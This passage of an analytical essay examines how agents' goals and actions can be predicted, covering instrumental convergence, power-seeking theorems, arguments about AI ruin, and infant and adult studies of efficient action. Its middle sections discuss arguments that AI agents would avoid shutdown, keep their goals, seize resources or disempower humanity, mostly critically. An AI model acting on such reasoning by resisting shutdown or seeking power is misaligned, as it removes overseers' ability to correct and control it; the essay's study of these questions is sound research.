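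A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese is just as useful for predicting its moves. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who finds this odd can count such scores as negative. They prove that the score is always zero when the agent's choices cannot affect the goal. The maximum score rises with the number of choices, so a high score in a long task may reflect only the task's length.

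When the observer doesn't know the goal, the measure uses whichever goal in a chosen set predicts best. Shah's problem returns if the set is too large. For example, if the set includes "make exactly the turns she makes", every driver with fixed habits gets the maximum score.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their cases don't seem to be a problem for the measure. In one, there is no cheese, so they say that wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing it as any other, and every mouse is equally directed towards it. They make a similar point about a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. The measure gives zero in both cases, which seems right because knowing the supposed goal would not help anyone predict the mouse's next move.

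Their objection about the precision of goals is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. In a grid with one piece of cheese, all these goals predict the same moves and get the same score, although they would lead to different behaviour in a grocery shop. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the measure shows how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system. Someone who follows Dennett can accept this, since he treats attributing a goal as a way of predicting behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept such measures as useful tools, provided that researchers state the assumptions openly.

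Looking inside an agent is not necessarily a better way to find its goal than observing its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to tell from the networks' internal numbers which task each had learned. These programs did no better than chance. This shows that the information is hard to extract in that way, but not that it is missing, since anyone could find out which task a network had learned by running it.

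They also question whether the method works with more than one agent. If two mice are after the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. A mouse that sees its rival walk away from the cheese has to work out whether the rival has a poor sense of smell or is bluffing. An observer predicting either mouse must then model what each believes about the other, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

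## Predicting agents whose plans or goals are unknown

An observer who infers a driver's goal from her route has to know which routes would suit each goal. This is easy to work out on a map with one bridge. But a beginner watching a grandmaster play chess knows the goal is to win and still can't tell which moves help.

### Being sure of the result but not the moves

The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, didn't know which move it would make next. They did know that it would try to win, and they could be confident that it would beat most opponents. AI safety researchers call this *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who described how hard it is for writers to imagine intelligences greater than their own. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on the AI safety website Arbital, notes that the more confident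 we are in a chess program's strength, the surer we become of the final result and the less sure of the next move.

Uncertainty about Deep Blue's next move differs from uncertainty about the next move of a player who moves at random. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and an observer who has no idea which is best gives each a probability of 5 per cent. The observer would give the same probabilities for a program that picks one of the 20 at random, but expects Deep Blue to win and the random program to lose.

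An observer can predict that an agent will reach its goal without being able to predict its steps. Suppose a maze has ten forks, each with a left and a right turn, and only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of turns leads out. One walker has a map and another tosses a coin at each fork. An observer who doesn't know the layout must give every sequence a probability of 1 in 1,024, whichever walker is inside. But the walker with the map will certainly get out, while the coin-tosser has one chance in 1,024, because only the first walker chooses turns to fit the layout. In chess, the rules determine which moves win, so nothing is hidden, but the observer is no better off because they can't do the calculation.

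An observer should also react differently to a surprising move from each player. If Deep Blue makes a move that looks bad, the observer should suspect that the move is better than it looks, because the program rated it above the alternatives. If the random program makes the same move, it is probably a blunder.

Knowing an agent's goal is not enough to predict the result with confidence. If Deep Blue plays against a copy of itself, we know that both programs are trying to win, but not which one will.

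### An argument that exact prediction is impossible

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argues that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the actions of a smarter agent, even if they know its final goals. Yampolskiy defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person and reasons by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

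Arbital similarly argues that anyone who always knew where Deep Blue would move could play chess at least as well by making those moves. However, the entry restricts the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play, and to predictions made without a machine's help.

In noughts and crosses, an adult can often predict the move of any competent opponent, however intelligent, because only one move prevents immediate defeat. A chess player in check may have only one legal move. And if the road map is complete, even a superintelligent driver who gets from S to G will cross the bridge at B. These cases don't contradict Yampolskiy's conclusion, which is about consistently predicting all of an agent's actions. But we can't tell from his conclusion alone whether a particular action is predictable, because that depends on the situation.

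Running a copy of the program is a more serious problem for the proof. A reader commenting on the Arbital entry points out that a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper to predict its moves exactly. This person would make the same decisions as Deep Blue without having its skill at chess, so the proof can't infer that someone who can make the same decisions is as smart. We could save that inference by counting the copy as part of the person's intelligence, but then the superintelligence may no longer be smarter than every person.

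Working out the agent's steps on paper would take far too long, but a second computer could do it by running a copy of the agent's program. Yampolskiy mentions Stephen Wolfram's claim that nobody can predict the complex behaviour of some programs without running them. This is a problem only for an observer who has no copy to run. The copy must also receive the same inputs as the original, which is easy to arrange in chess but much harder for an agent that deals with people all day.

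Less exact predictions can also succeed where exact ones fail. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can be better than chance. He cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some physical processes are predictable in outline even though nobody can predict their details by a shortcut. Similarly, a beginner can predict that Deep Blue won't give away its queen for nothing. An engineer deciding how strong to make the bridge at B needs to know how many drivers will cross it, but not whether they will then turn off at D or E.

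Yampolskiy himself predicts that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, meaning goals they pursue as a means to something else. If he is right, we can predict some of an agent's steps without knowing its final goal.

### Steps that suit many goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence will do. If its designers succeeded in giving it a particular goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If they made it by copying a human brain, it may have inherited human motives. Otherwise, we can look for steps that would be useful whatever its goal is.

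Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One example is self-preservation, because an agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal. Another is keeping the same final goal, because an agent whose goal changes will probably stop working towards the old one. His other examples include better thinking, better technology and more resources. He allows for exceptions, such as an agent changing its own goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain.

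To try this on the road map, suppose we know only that the driver starts at S and wants to reach one of the other six places, each equally likely.

| Goal | Quickest route | Must the driver be at B? |
|---|---|---|
| A | S–A | No |
| B | S–A–B | Yes |
| C | S–C | No |
| D | S–A–B–D | Yes |
| E | S–A–B–E | Yes |
| G | S–A–B–D–G or S–A–B–E–G | Yes |

Four of the six goals require being at B, so a driver who reaches her goal will be at B at some point with probability at least two thirds, however she chooses her route. If she also follows the least-cost rule, she will go to A with probability five sixths, although she has to go there only when A is her goal. Her most probable step is therefore going to A, even though more goals require going to B.

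These figures depend on how we count and weight goals. If we treat ten parking bays at D as ten separate goals, 13 of 15 goals require B. If nine out of ten drivers who leave S are going to a shop at A, few drivers will cross the bridge. The figures also depend on the available actions, because extra actions can remove landmarks. With a ferry from S to D, B itself is the only one of the six goals that still requires B.

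### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues turned the idea of convergence into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a simplified version before criticising it. An agent moves among a finite number of states, each of which gives it a reward, and later rewards count for less. Turner and colleagues assume that the agent always follows an optimal policy, meaning one with the highest possible total reward.

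They also need a way to count goals, so they start with any assignment of rewards to states, or any probability distribution over such assignments, and swap the rewards among the states in every possible way. A claim holds for "most" goals if at least as many of these rearrangements favour it as favour the opposite.

The power of a state is, roughly, the average over the possible goals of the best total reward that the agent could go on to collect from there. Turner and colleagues prove two main results:

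- If the futures open to an agent in one state include a copy of the futures open to it in another, the first state gives it at least as much power for most goals. A copy here means the same pattern of possible futures, with the states relabelled.
- If two actions lead to separate regions that the agent can't reach in any other way, and the region behind one action contains a copy of the region behind the other, the action that leads to the larger region is at least as likely to be optimal for most goals.

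For example, suppose an agent can either switch itself off permanently or enter a room and settle in one of three states. Its reward depends only on its final state, and the four possible final states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Being switched off has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 possible orders, and a state in the room has it in the other 18, so the agent enters the room in three quarters of the cases.

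Requiring the regions to be separate excludes many ordinary choices. On the road map, a driver who goes to A can still turn back and go to C, so we can't use the theorem about actions to compare these two first steps.

Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid being shut down, since a permanent shutdown closes off every other future. They also conjecture that agents that care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but the theorems do not prove this. An agent may also keep its options open only until it chooses among them. The agent in the example enters the room in order to settle in one state, and it then gives up the other two. Keeping options open does lead an agent to avoid some irreversible changes, which may be reassuring, but the agent is protecting its own options and not necessarily those of others.

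### Agents with random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests Bostrom's thesis on an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so Gallow draws Sia's desires at random. Each possible world gets a number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. The numbers are independent of one another, and each is distributed symmetrically around the same expected value. A world's description includes what Sia does, so two different acts never lead to the same world.

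Gallow proves that, for any two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. The same is true of any two complete plans, if Sia chooses a plan at the start and sticks to it. So if one plan begins by gathering resources and another doesn't, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one.

Biases do appear, however, when there are more than two options or several stages. Gallow finds three:

- Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The value of an uncertain act is an average over several worlds, and averages of random numbers tend to be less extreme. If the numbers follow a bell curve and a certain outcome has a spread of 1, an even chance of two outcomes has a spread of 0.71, and an even chance of four has a spread of 0.5. An act with a wider spread is more often the best option, and also more often the worst. In one of Gallow's examples, this gives three acts probabilities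 of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.
- Sia is more likely to choose acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and there are five prizes in all. Today's prize is the best of the five only one time in five, so Sia waits with a probability of 80 per cent.
- In many simple decisions, Sia is more likely to keep its desires than to change them. Suppose Sia can keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Of the three worlds that may result, two involve keeping its desires. If all three numbers come from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires two times in three.

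Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement. A bias towards having more choices can put survival at risk. In one example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, and it gets the same choice again each time it survives. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin with roulette, so a Sia that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it will probably play.

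An act can also be unlikely even when an agent is biased toward it. Gallow points out that people asked for a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but are unlikely to choose either.

A good reply to the result about pairs of plans is that many plans can share a first step even if none is more probable than the others. In the table of six goals, each destination is equally likely, but five of the six quickest routes begin with the drive to A. Predicting whether an agent will start by gathering resources therefore requires comparing all the plans that begin this way with all the plans that don't.

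Gallow's bias towards more choices partly answers this, but a first step can be useful even if it doesn't increase the number of choices. Suppose a counter stands at 0, and an agent has ten moves to bring it as close as possible to a target. The target is equally likely to be any whole number from −100 to 100. Each move adds 1, subtracts 1 or does nothing. The agent can instead use its first move to fit a gear, after which each of the other nine moves adds 10, subtracts 10 or does nothing. Fitting the gear lets the agent get closer to 170 of the 201 possible targets, about 85 per cent.

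Suppose instead that the agent cares about the whole sequence of moves, and that every sequence gets an independent random value, as in Gallow's model. Each of the four possible first moves can be followed by 3⁹ = 19,683 sequences, so the best sequence is equally likely to begin with any of the four. The agent therefore has only a 25 per cent chance of fitting the gear.

The prediction is strong for these outcome goals and disappears for random history goals. Gallow includes history goals because a real agent may care about what it does as well as what results. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of π, for example, may not want to stop to seize more resources. But it is hard to believe that an agent's liking for one history would be unrelated to its liking for another that differs in a single trivial move. If similar histories have similar values, the gear may again be useful for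 most goals, depending on what the agent counts as similar.

### Useful steps that agents don't take

Thorstad argues that Bostrom conflates two claims in his thesis. One is that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. The other is that a wide range of agents will probably pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Gallow similarly argues that being a billionaire would be useful, but for most people trying to become one isn't worth the time and the risk of failure.

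Thorstad adds that arguments for an AI catastrophe need a much stronger claim, that many agents would pursue such things far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He thinks the theorems don't establish this, because they concern agents that avoid shutdown, and an agent may do that without trying to disempower anyone. Power in the theorems also means only being in a good position to pursue one's goals, which might be to save the whales or help people.

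He also questions the way the theorems count goals. Suppose we replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of every other region, so the theorem implies that going there is at least as likely to be optimal as any alternative. If we accept this, we can solve the problem of shutdown by offering agents a Dreamland. If we instead reply that a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same, we can no longer rely on the number of states. The two-lane street raised the same problem of counting near-copies as separate options.

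Thorstad's third objection is that we learn little about what an agent will do by rearranging its values. He gives the value 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but this doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list means that most rearrangements would make him a criminal, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, most rearrangements of an agent's rewards may favour avoiding shutdown, even if its training was very unlikely to produce any of them.

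This is a strong objection to treating the share of rearrangements as a probability, but it doesn't show that training will produce good values. Thorstad argues that language models understand human morality well enough to make extreme mistakes less likely. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused. That refusal is weak evidence about how a model will act when carrying out a task, as the recklessness Anthropic found in its own models suggests.

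### When power is a good predictor

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the thesis. He defines an agent's power by the range of *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. He considers an agent that maximizes expected utility and whose goal is chosen at random. The distribution of possible goals treats all outcomes alike and excludes no goal in advance, except that the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others.

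Suppose the agent must choose between two positions, X and Y. If X offers every lottery that Y offers and some others, the agent is more likely to choose X. If X extends Y's range of lotteries in every direction, so that the agent can always shift a little more probability towards whatever it prefers, the agent will almost certainly choose X. Tarsney also compares positions that lead to different outcomes. If we can relabel the outcomes so that X extends Y's range in every direction, the agent is still more likely to choose X, but may choose Y if it prefers Y's outcomes.

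Tarsney's results are more favourable to Bostrom than Gallow's, partly because Tarsney's agent cares only about final outcomes, and different paths can lead to the same outcome. For example, survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery over outcomes left, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information can't reduce an agent's power, because the agent can ignore it.

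Gallow objects that if we define power as the ability to pursue one's ends without sacrifice, power is useful by definition, which makes the claim uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his results also apply to sacrifices, since an agent that values a more powerful position will accept some risk to reach it. But he admits that most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others. Which option the agent prefers may then depend on its goal.

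He proves that no ranking of positions by power can settle all such cases. His proof uses a choice like this one, shown for four outcomes. In position X, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of ⅓ each. In position Y, it can raise the probability of one outcome to ½, leaving the other three at ⅙ each.

| Agent | Chance of a good outcome from X | Chance of a good outcome from Y | Choice |
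|---|---|---|---|
| Finds three outcomes good and one bad | 1 | ⅚ | X |
| Finds one outcome good and three bad | ⅓ | ½ | Y |

Agents want the power to prevent the worst outcome if they are easy to please, and to bring about the best one if they are hard to please. To predict which position a random agent will choose, we need to know which kind is more common.

Power predicts behaviour better when the agent has a good chance of getting nearly all of it. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could choose its favourite, so no other position can be better for it, whether it is easy or hard to please. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, and may be worth large sacrifices and risks unless the agent can already expect something close to what it wants. Tarsney thinks convergence may be relatively uninformative in a world of many powerful agents, where seeking power is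 dangerous and nobody can hope to control everything.

An agent that seeks power in this sense need not take any from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they will agree to any topping one of them suggests. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one agent's gain in power is at least partly another's loss. Tarsney also points out that a weak prediction can still matter, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

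### Drawing a plan at random

Another argument for predicting dangerous steps starts with plans rather than agents. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rob Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, "weighted by length". We know only that the plan would achieve some extremely ambitious technological goal, such as running a fast simulation of a human brain. Bensinger argues that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

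One reason he gives is that such a hard task usually requires knowledge and technology that would also make many other dangerous things possible. Another is that plans are more likely to succeed if they include gathering as many resources as possible and removing potential threats. People are potential threats, and our bodies and the things we need to live are resources.

The point about knowledge holds however we draw the plan. If nobody can simulate a brain without certain technology, having that technology is a landmark, and every successful plan includes it. But a plan can include a dangerous technology without using it to harm anyone. To conclude that most successful plans would kill people, we need to know which plans are more probable.

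The goal doesn't determine how probable each plan is. Infinitely many plans may achieve it, and they can't all be equally probable, because infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1. Weighting plans by length solves this by making long plans less probable, but it is an extra principle, like the least-cost rule.

The map shows how much the choice of principle matters. Suppose the driver wants to get from S to G, and the ferry from S to D takes 9 minutes, so that S–D–G takes 12 minutes in two steps. The bridge routes take 8 or 9 minutes in four steps. We consider only routes that visit no place twice, and compare two ways of weighting them:

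| Weighting | Probability of S–D–G |
|---|---|
| By length: each extra step divides the weight by 10 | 95% |
| By cost: the exponential formula with β = 1 per minute | Less than 1% |

Both calculations use the same map and goal, but one makes the ferry almost certain and the other makes it very unlikely. The length of a plan also depends on how we describe it. If we treat "cross the bridge from S to G" as a single action, crossing the bridge becomes the shortest plan.

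The two principles can also disagree about ambitious plans. "Take over every computer" is short to write, but carrying it out may have a very high cost if people resist. A plan to rent computers, hire staff and get permission takes many more words but may have a much lower cost. However, weighting by cost doesn't guarantee a harmless plan. Taking over every computer might have a low cost for an agent that nobody can resist, and harm to people makes a plan less probable only if the cost function includes it.

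In the online discussion of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, one commenter asks why lethal plans should dominate once we consider only plans that succeed. Bensinger's reasons suggest that seizing resources makes a plan more likely to succeed, so plans that do this will be more common among successful plans than among plans in general. Their share of the successful plans depends on how common they are to begin with and how much more often they succeed. Suppose one plan in 1,000 seizes resources on a huge scale. If such plans succeed 100 times as often as the rest, they make up only 9 per cent of the successful plans. If they succeed 100,000 times as often, they make up 99 per cent. Bensinger expects the goal to be so hard that gentler plans almost never work, but he doesn't estimate either number in the essay.

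The AI researcher Quintin Pope objects in the same discussion that we can describe any process that generates plans as a weighted random draw. Human planning fits this description too, so the conclusion depends on showing that AI systems weight plans differently from people in a way that matters. Pope thinks training on human data gives AI systems at least some human-like tendencies. Another participant replies that artificial networks lack many features of human biology and culture, so their plans will differ from ours far more than people's plans differ from each other.

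In a footnote, the MIRI essay concedes that neither random plans nor the plans of brilliant people are a particularly good approximation of machine-learning systems. Bensinger claims that AI systems will be more like random plans in the ways that matter. This seems doubtful if, as a commenter suggests, we ask a system to predict how a person would do the task and then follow that plan. The relevant plans would then be those that the system expects from people, which are very different from the set of all plans that would work.

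## Experiments on what infants and adults expect of others

People routinely predict each other's actions, even though they rarely know every plan that would work. To study how, psychologists show infants and adults short films of agents, mostly simple shapes. Because the experimenters decide how the agents move, the studies show what observers assume about agents, not how real agents behave.

### The ball and the barrier

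Infants can't tell us what they expect, but they tend to look longer at events that adults find surprising. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) used this tendency to test one-year-olds. *Goal attribution without agency cues* (Csibra, Gergely and colleagues, 1999) continued the work with younger infants.

*Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) describes the procedure. Experimenters show an infant a film in which one ball approaches another, jumps over a barrier between them and stops beside the second ball. They repeat the film until the infant loses interest, a process called *habituation*. Then they remove the barrier and show two new films, one in which the ball makes the same jump although nothing is in its way, and one in which it goes straight to the second ball.

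Infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer at the jump, even though they had already seen it many times and the straight path was new to them. A simple preference for novelty would have made them look longer at the straight path.

Other infants first saw a film in which the barrier stood behind the moving ball, so the ball jumped over nothing. They then watched the same two test films but did not look longer at the jump. The first group's reaction therefore depended on having seen the ball jump for a reason.

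Infants can attribute a goal to a ball that doesn't look alive. Csibra reports that they are more likely to attribute goals to things that start moving by themselves, but also do so when they haven't seen how the movement began.

Woodward and Sommerville found a similar pattern with human hands. Twelve-month-olds watched a hand touch one of two transparent boxes, open it and take out a toy. When the experimenters swapped the toys, the infants looked longer if the hand touched the same box as before, which now held the other toy. If the toys had been in front of the boxes all along, so the hand didn't need to open one, the infants had no clear expectation about which box it would touch.

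### The principle of rational action

In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, Csibra and Gergely explain the barrier results with the *principle of rational action*, under which a goal explains an action only if the action seems the most justifiable way to reach that goal in the situation. In *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, Gergely and Csibra (2003) state the principle more narrowly, assuming that agents achieve their goals by "the most efficient means available". This narrower version is stronger than Popper's rationality principle, which requires only that agents act appropriately, and it amounts to the least-cost rule if the cost is the length of the path.

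The goal alone could not have produced the infants' expectation. An infant who has worked out only that the ball is trying to reach the other ball would have no reason to find either test film odd, since both end with the ball there. To find the jump odd, the infant must also notice that the barrier has gone and expect the ball to take the shorter path now open to it.

The infant must also assume that jumping was not part of the ball's goal. If the ball had the history goal of getting there by jumping, it would have reason to jump again. It would be natural to attribute that goal to a ball that jumps over nothing, and infants who saw such a ball did not expect it to go straight.

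An observer who accepts the principle can also use it to infer the goal or the situation. In one film, a large ball chases a small one, which slips through a gap between two barriers. The large ball goes round the barriers, and both balls leave the screen before the large one catches up. When the experimenters widened the gap, 12-month-olds looked longer if the large ball still took the detour. When the experimenters showed what happened off screen, infants looked longer if the large ball went past the small one than if it stopped beside the small one. They seem to have inferred a goal they had never seen the ball achieve.

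Infants could form these expectations without thinking about what the ball believes. Csibra and Gergely suggest that infants relate the action directly to the barrier and the destination, and only later learn to attribute beliefs and desires, as Dennett's intentional stance does. They admit that their experiments cannot rule out that infants already attribute desires. If they are right, the youngest observers predict from the situation as it is, so their predictions would fail when the agent is mistaken about it, as when a driver wrongly believes that the road to A is shut.

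### Lower cost or familiar movement

A straight path is shorter than a jump, but it is also a more ordinary way to move. Infants might expect agents to travel along the ground in straight lines whenever they can, without comparing the effort each path takes. They might also learn during the experiment that this particular ball is efficient, or that it always jumps just high enough to clear the barrier.

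Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, tested these explanations in three experiments, each with 20 infants. In the films, a red ball with eyes and a smile headed for a blue cone, a barrier dropped from above, and the ball backed away and then jumped. The barrier was 3, 5 or 6 units high in the habituation films and 1 unit high in the test films, where the ball jumped either 4.5 or 9.5 units high. Both test paths were curved, so a preference for straight lines would not favor either one. Of the two jumps, the infants had already seen only the higher one.

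The experiments differed in whether the barrier landed in the ball's way or beyond the cone:

| Barrier during habituation | Barrier during the test | Looking at the high jump | Looking at the low jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the way | In the way | 16.2 seconds | 11.4 seconds |
| Beyond the cone | Beyond the cone | 11.2 seconds | 12.8 seconds |
| Beyond the cone | In the way | 12.5 seconds | 10.2 seconds |

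The small difference in the middle row could easily be due to chance, which suggests that infants don't simply prefer to watch higher or faster jumps. The infants in the bottom row had only seen the ball jump for no reason, so they had no evidence that it was efficient. They still looked longer at the high jump once there was something to jump over.

The difference between the experiments in the top two rows is less certain. If the barrier's position made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time, or about 8 per cent if we leave out one infant with unusual results. The preferences in the top and bottom rows hold up better when we do the same.

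These experiments also leave open how infants judge how efficient an action is. Liu and Spelke note that infants may consider only how long or indirect a path is, and not the force or planning it requires. The infants found the lower of two jumps over the low barrier less surprising, but they saw no other jumps over it, so we don't know whether they expected the lowest jump possible.

### Choosing the cheaper of two goals

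In all these films the ball has one destination. Schlingloff-Nemecz, Csibra and colleagues (2024), in *Infants expect an agent to choose a goal that can be reached*, asked what infants expect when an agent has two possible destinations. The two options were identical red balls, so their overall value to the agent differed only because of the effort needed to reach them.

The experiment included 48 infants aged 14 to 16 months. The infants first saw a small blue figure go through a door in a wall to reach a ball, sometimes using a near door and sometimes a far one. In the test, both doors opened, with a ball behind each. The figure began to move, and the film froze before its destination was clear. An eye-tracker then recorded for ten seconds where the infants looked. A control film had doors but no balls.

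Of the time infants spent looking at the two options, 61 per cent went to the nearer one when the balls were there and 54 per cent when they were not. With the balls there, the data fitted a preference for the nearer option about 74 times better than they fitted equal looking, but there was no evidence of a preference without them. When Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues compared the two conditions directly, however, they found no evidence of a difference. They had planned both analyses in advance, and only one supported their hypothesis.

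They also point out that infants may have looked for a ball near the figure and stopped when they found one, without comparing the effort of the two trips. An experiment in which the nearest ball takes the most effort to reach could distinguish between these explanations.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that 10-month-olds looked equally long whether an agent jumped a low wall to reach one object or a high wall to reach another. The infants may have thought the object behind the high wall was worth more to the agent. Other research has found that infants of this age infer how much an agent values something from the effort it makes to get it. An observer who reasons this way can explain either choice afterwards, but can't predict the choice without already knowing the values.

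This difficulty disappears when both actions lead to the same goal. In the study *Better Together*, 14-month-olds looked for an average of 10.3 seconds when an agent took a difficult way to its goal and 8.1 seconds when it took an easy one.

### Do infants predict, or only react?

Looking times measure how infants react to an event after they have seen it. To test whether infants predict an event, researchers have tracked their eyes to see if they look ahead to where an agent is about to go. The results don't always agree with those from looking-time studies.

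*Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* measured both looking time and anticipatory looks in nine-month-olds. The infants repeatedly saw an agent move to one of two objects, and the experimenters then swapped the objects. The infants looked longer when the agent took its old path to the other object, as if they had expected it to pursue the same object as before. But on the first test trial, they tended to look in advance to where that object used to be. These anticipatory looks suggest that they were predicting from the agent's past movements and not from its goal.

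One reply is that infants need more time to use what they know about goals. Krogh-Jespersen and Woodward (2014), in *Making Smart Social Judgments Takes Time*, showed 40 infants aged 15 months an actor who either grasped an object or brushed it with the back of her hand. After seeing her grasp it, infants looked ahead to the object she had chosen, but took longer to make these predictions. They made no such predictions after seeing her brush it.

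Another reply is that eye movements are an unreliable measure of what infants expect, because a child who doesn't look ahead may still have an expectation. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated a well-known test of whether two-year-olds understand false beliefs. Even in the part of the test meant to check that the children could anticipate the agent's action, only about half of the 160 looked to where the agent was about to act.

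Looking times may not be a reliable measure of what infants expect. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* notes that researchers still disagree about whether infants look longer because an event violates their ideas about agents or because of simpler features of what they see. Longer looking may reflect a wish to find out more as well as surprise.

Researchers also disagree about where infants' expectations come from. *The Relation Between Goal-Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation* contrasts two kinds of theory, one in which infants understand actions through their own experience of moving, and one in which they rely on visible cues, such as an object moving by itself. Six-month-olds cannot jump, so experience of jumping cannot easily explain their reaction to the high jump.

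Older children can be asked what they expect. Gönül and Paulus (2021), in *Children's reasoning about the efficiency of others' actions*, showed 62 children aged 3 to 6 drawings of a person or animal at a fork, where a short path and a long, U-shaped path both led to the other side. The experimenter explained where the character wanted to go and asked which path it would take. Children aged 4 and over chose the short path more often than chance, but 3-year-olds did not. Another 26 three-year-olds did no better when the experimenter added that the character wanted to get there as fast as possible.

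The children in the main test had all correctly pointed out the short and long paths beforehand. So the 3-year-olds knew the goal, the available paths and which one was shorter, but still did not predict that the agent would take the short path. They seem to have lacked, or failed to use, the assumption that agents choose the shorter way.

Gönül and Paulus moved the character along one of the paths and asked other children why it had gone that way. The 3-year-olds rarely mentioned length or speed. They often said where the character was going, which would explain either path equally well.

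Puzzlingly, 3-year-olds fail a test that much younger infants seem to pass. Gönül and Paulus suggest that children first have knowledge they can use only in perceiving and acting, and later turn it into a form they can reason and talk about. On this view, children may react to an unnecessary jump as infants, years before they can predict a short path when asked.

### Adults watching aliens in a maze

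Researchers can compare adults' judgements with exact calculations. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed people films of a dot moving across a grid of 17 by 9 squares with three possible goals, A, B and C, and told them the dot was an intelligent alien. A wall extended up from the bottom edge, and in some films it had a gap the alien could pass through. The film paused partway, and 16 people rated how likely each goal was.

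People took account of paths that the alien had not taken. With goal A in the top right corner and goal B in the bottom right, an alien that went over a solid wall could have been heading for either. If the wall had a gap, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B after the same movements, because an alien heading for B could have taken a shortcut through it.

Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with four models. Three of them use inverse planning and assume noisy rationality, with distance as the cost, but allow for different kinds of goal:

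- In the fixed-goal model, the alien heads for one place throughout, and any detour is noise.
- In the changing-goal model, the alien may switch to a different goal after any step.
- In the subgoal model, the alien may want to visit another place on the way.

The fourth model is a simple rule of thumb, by which the alien is probably heading for whatever it last moved towards.

A second experiment showed another 16 people the alien's path up to a late point and asked which goal it had in mind at an earlier one. In a third, 23 people watched an alien make one or more complete journeys to the same goal. They then judged whether it would take a direct or an indirect route from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model and people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation:

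| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The experiment on new routes comes closest to testing how people predict steps from a goal. If an alien's path bent only to get round a wall, people expected the alien to go directly to its goal from a new starting point. If the alien went out of its way for no visible reason, they began to expect a detour through the same spot. They were more confident of this when they had seen the alien do it from several starting points, or when the detour was larger.

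People first assumed that the agent had an outcome goal and would take a short path to it. When the situation could not explain a detour, they inferred a history goal, "go there first". The fixed-goal model failed because it always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model treated each detour as a change of mind, so it predicted more changes of mind rather than a repeat of the same detour.

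The high correlations should be interpreted with some care. In the experiment on current goals, the rule of thumb did almost as well as the best model, and the two differed mainly on a few films. The best model and the best-fitting amount of noise varied across the three experiments. Baker and colleagues used a statistical check against overfitting, so the results are good evidence that people expect roughly efficient movement, but the kinds of goal that people considered depended on the task.

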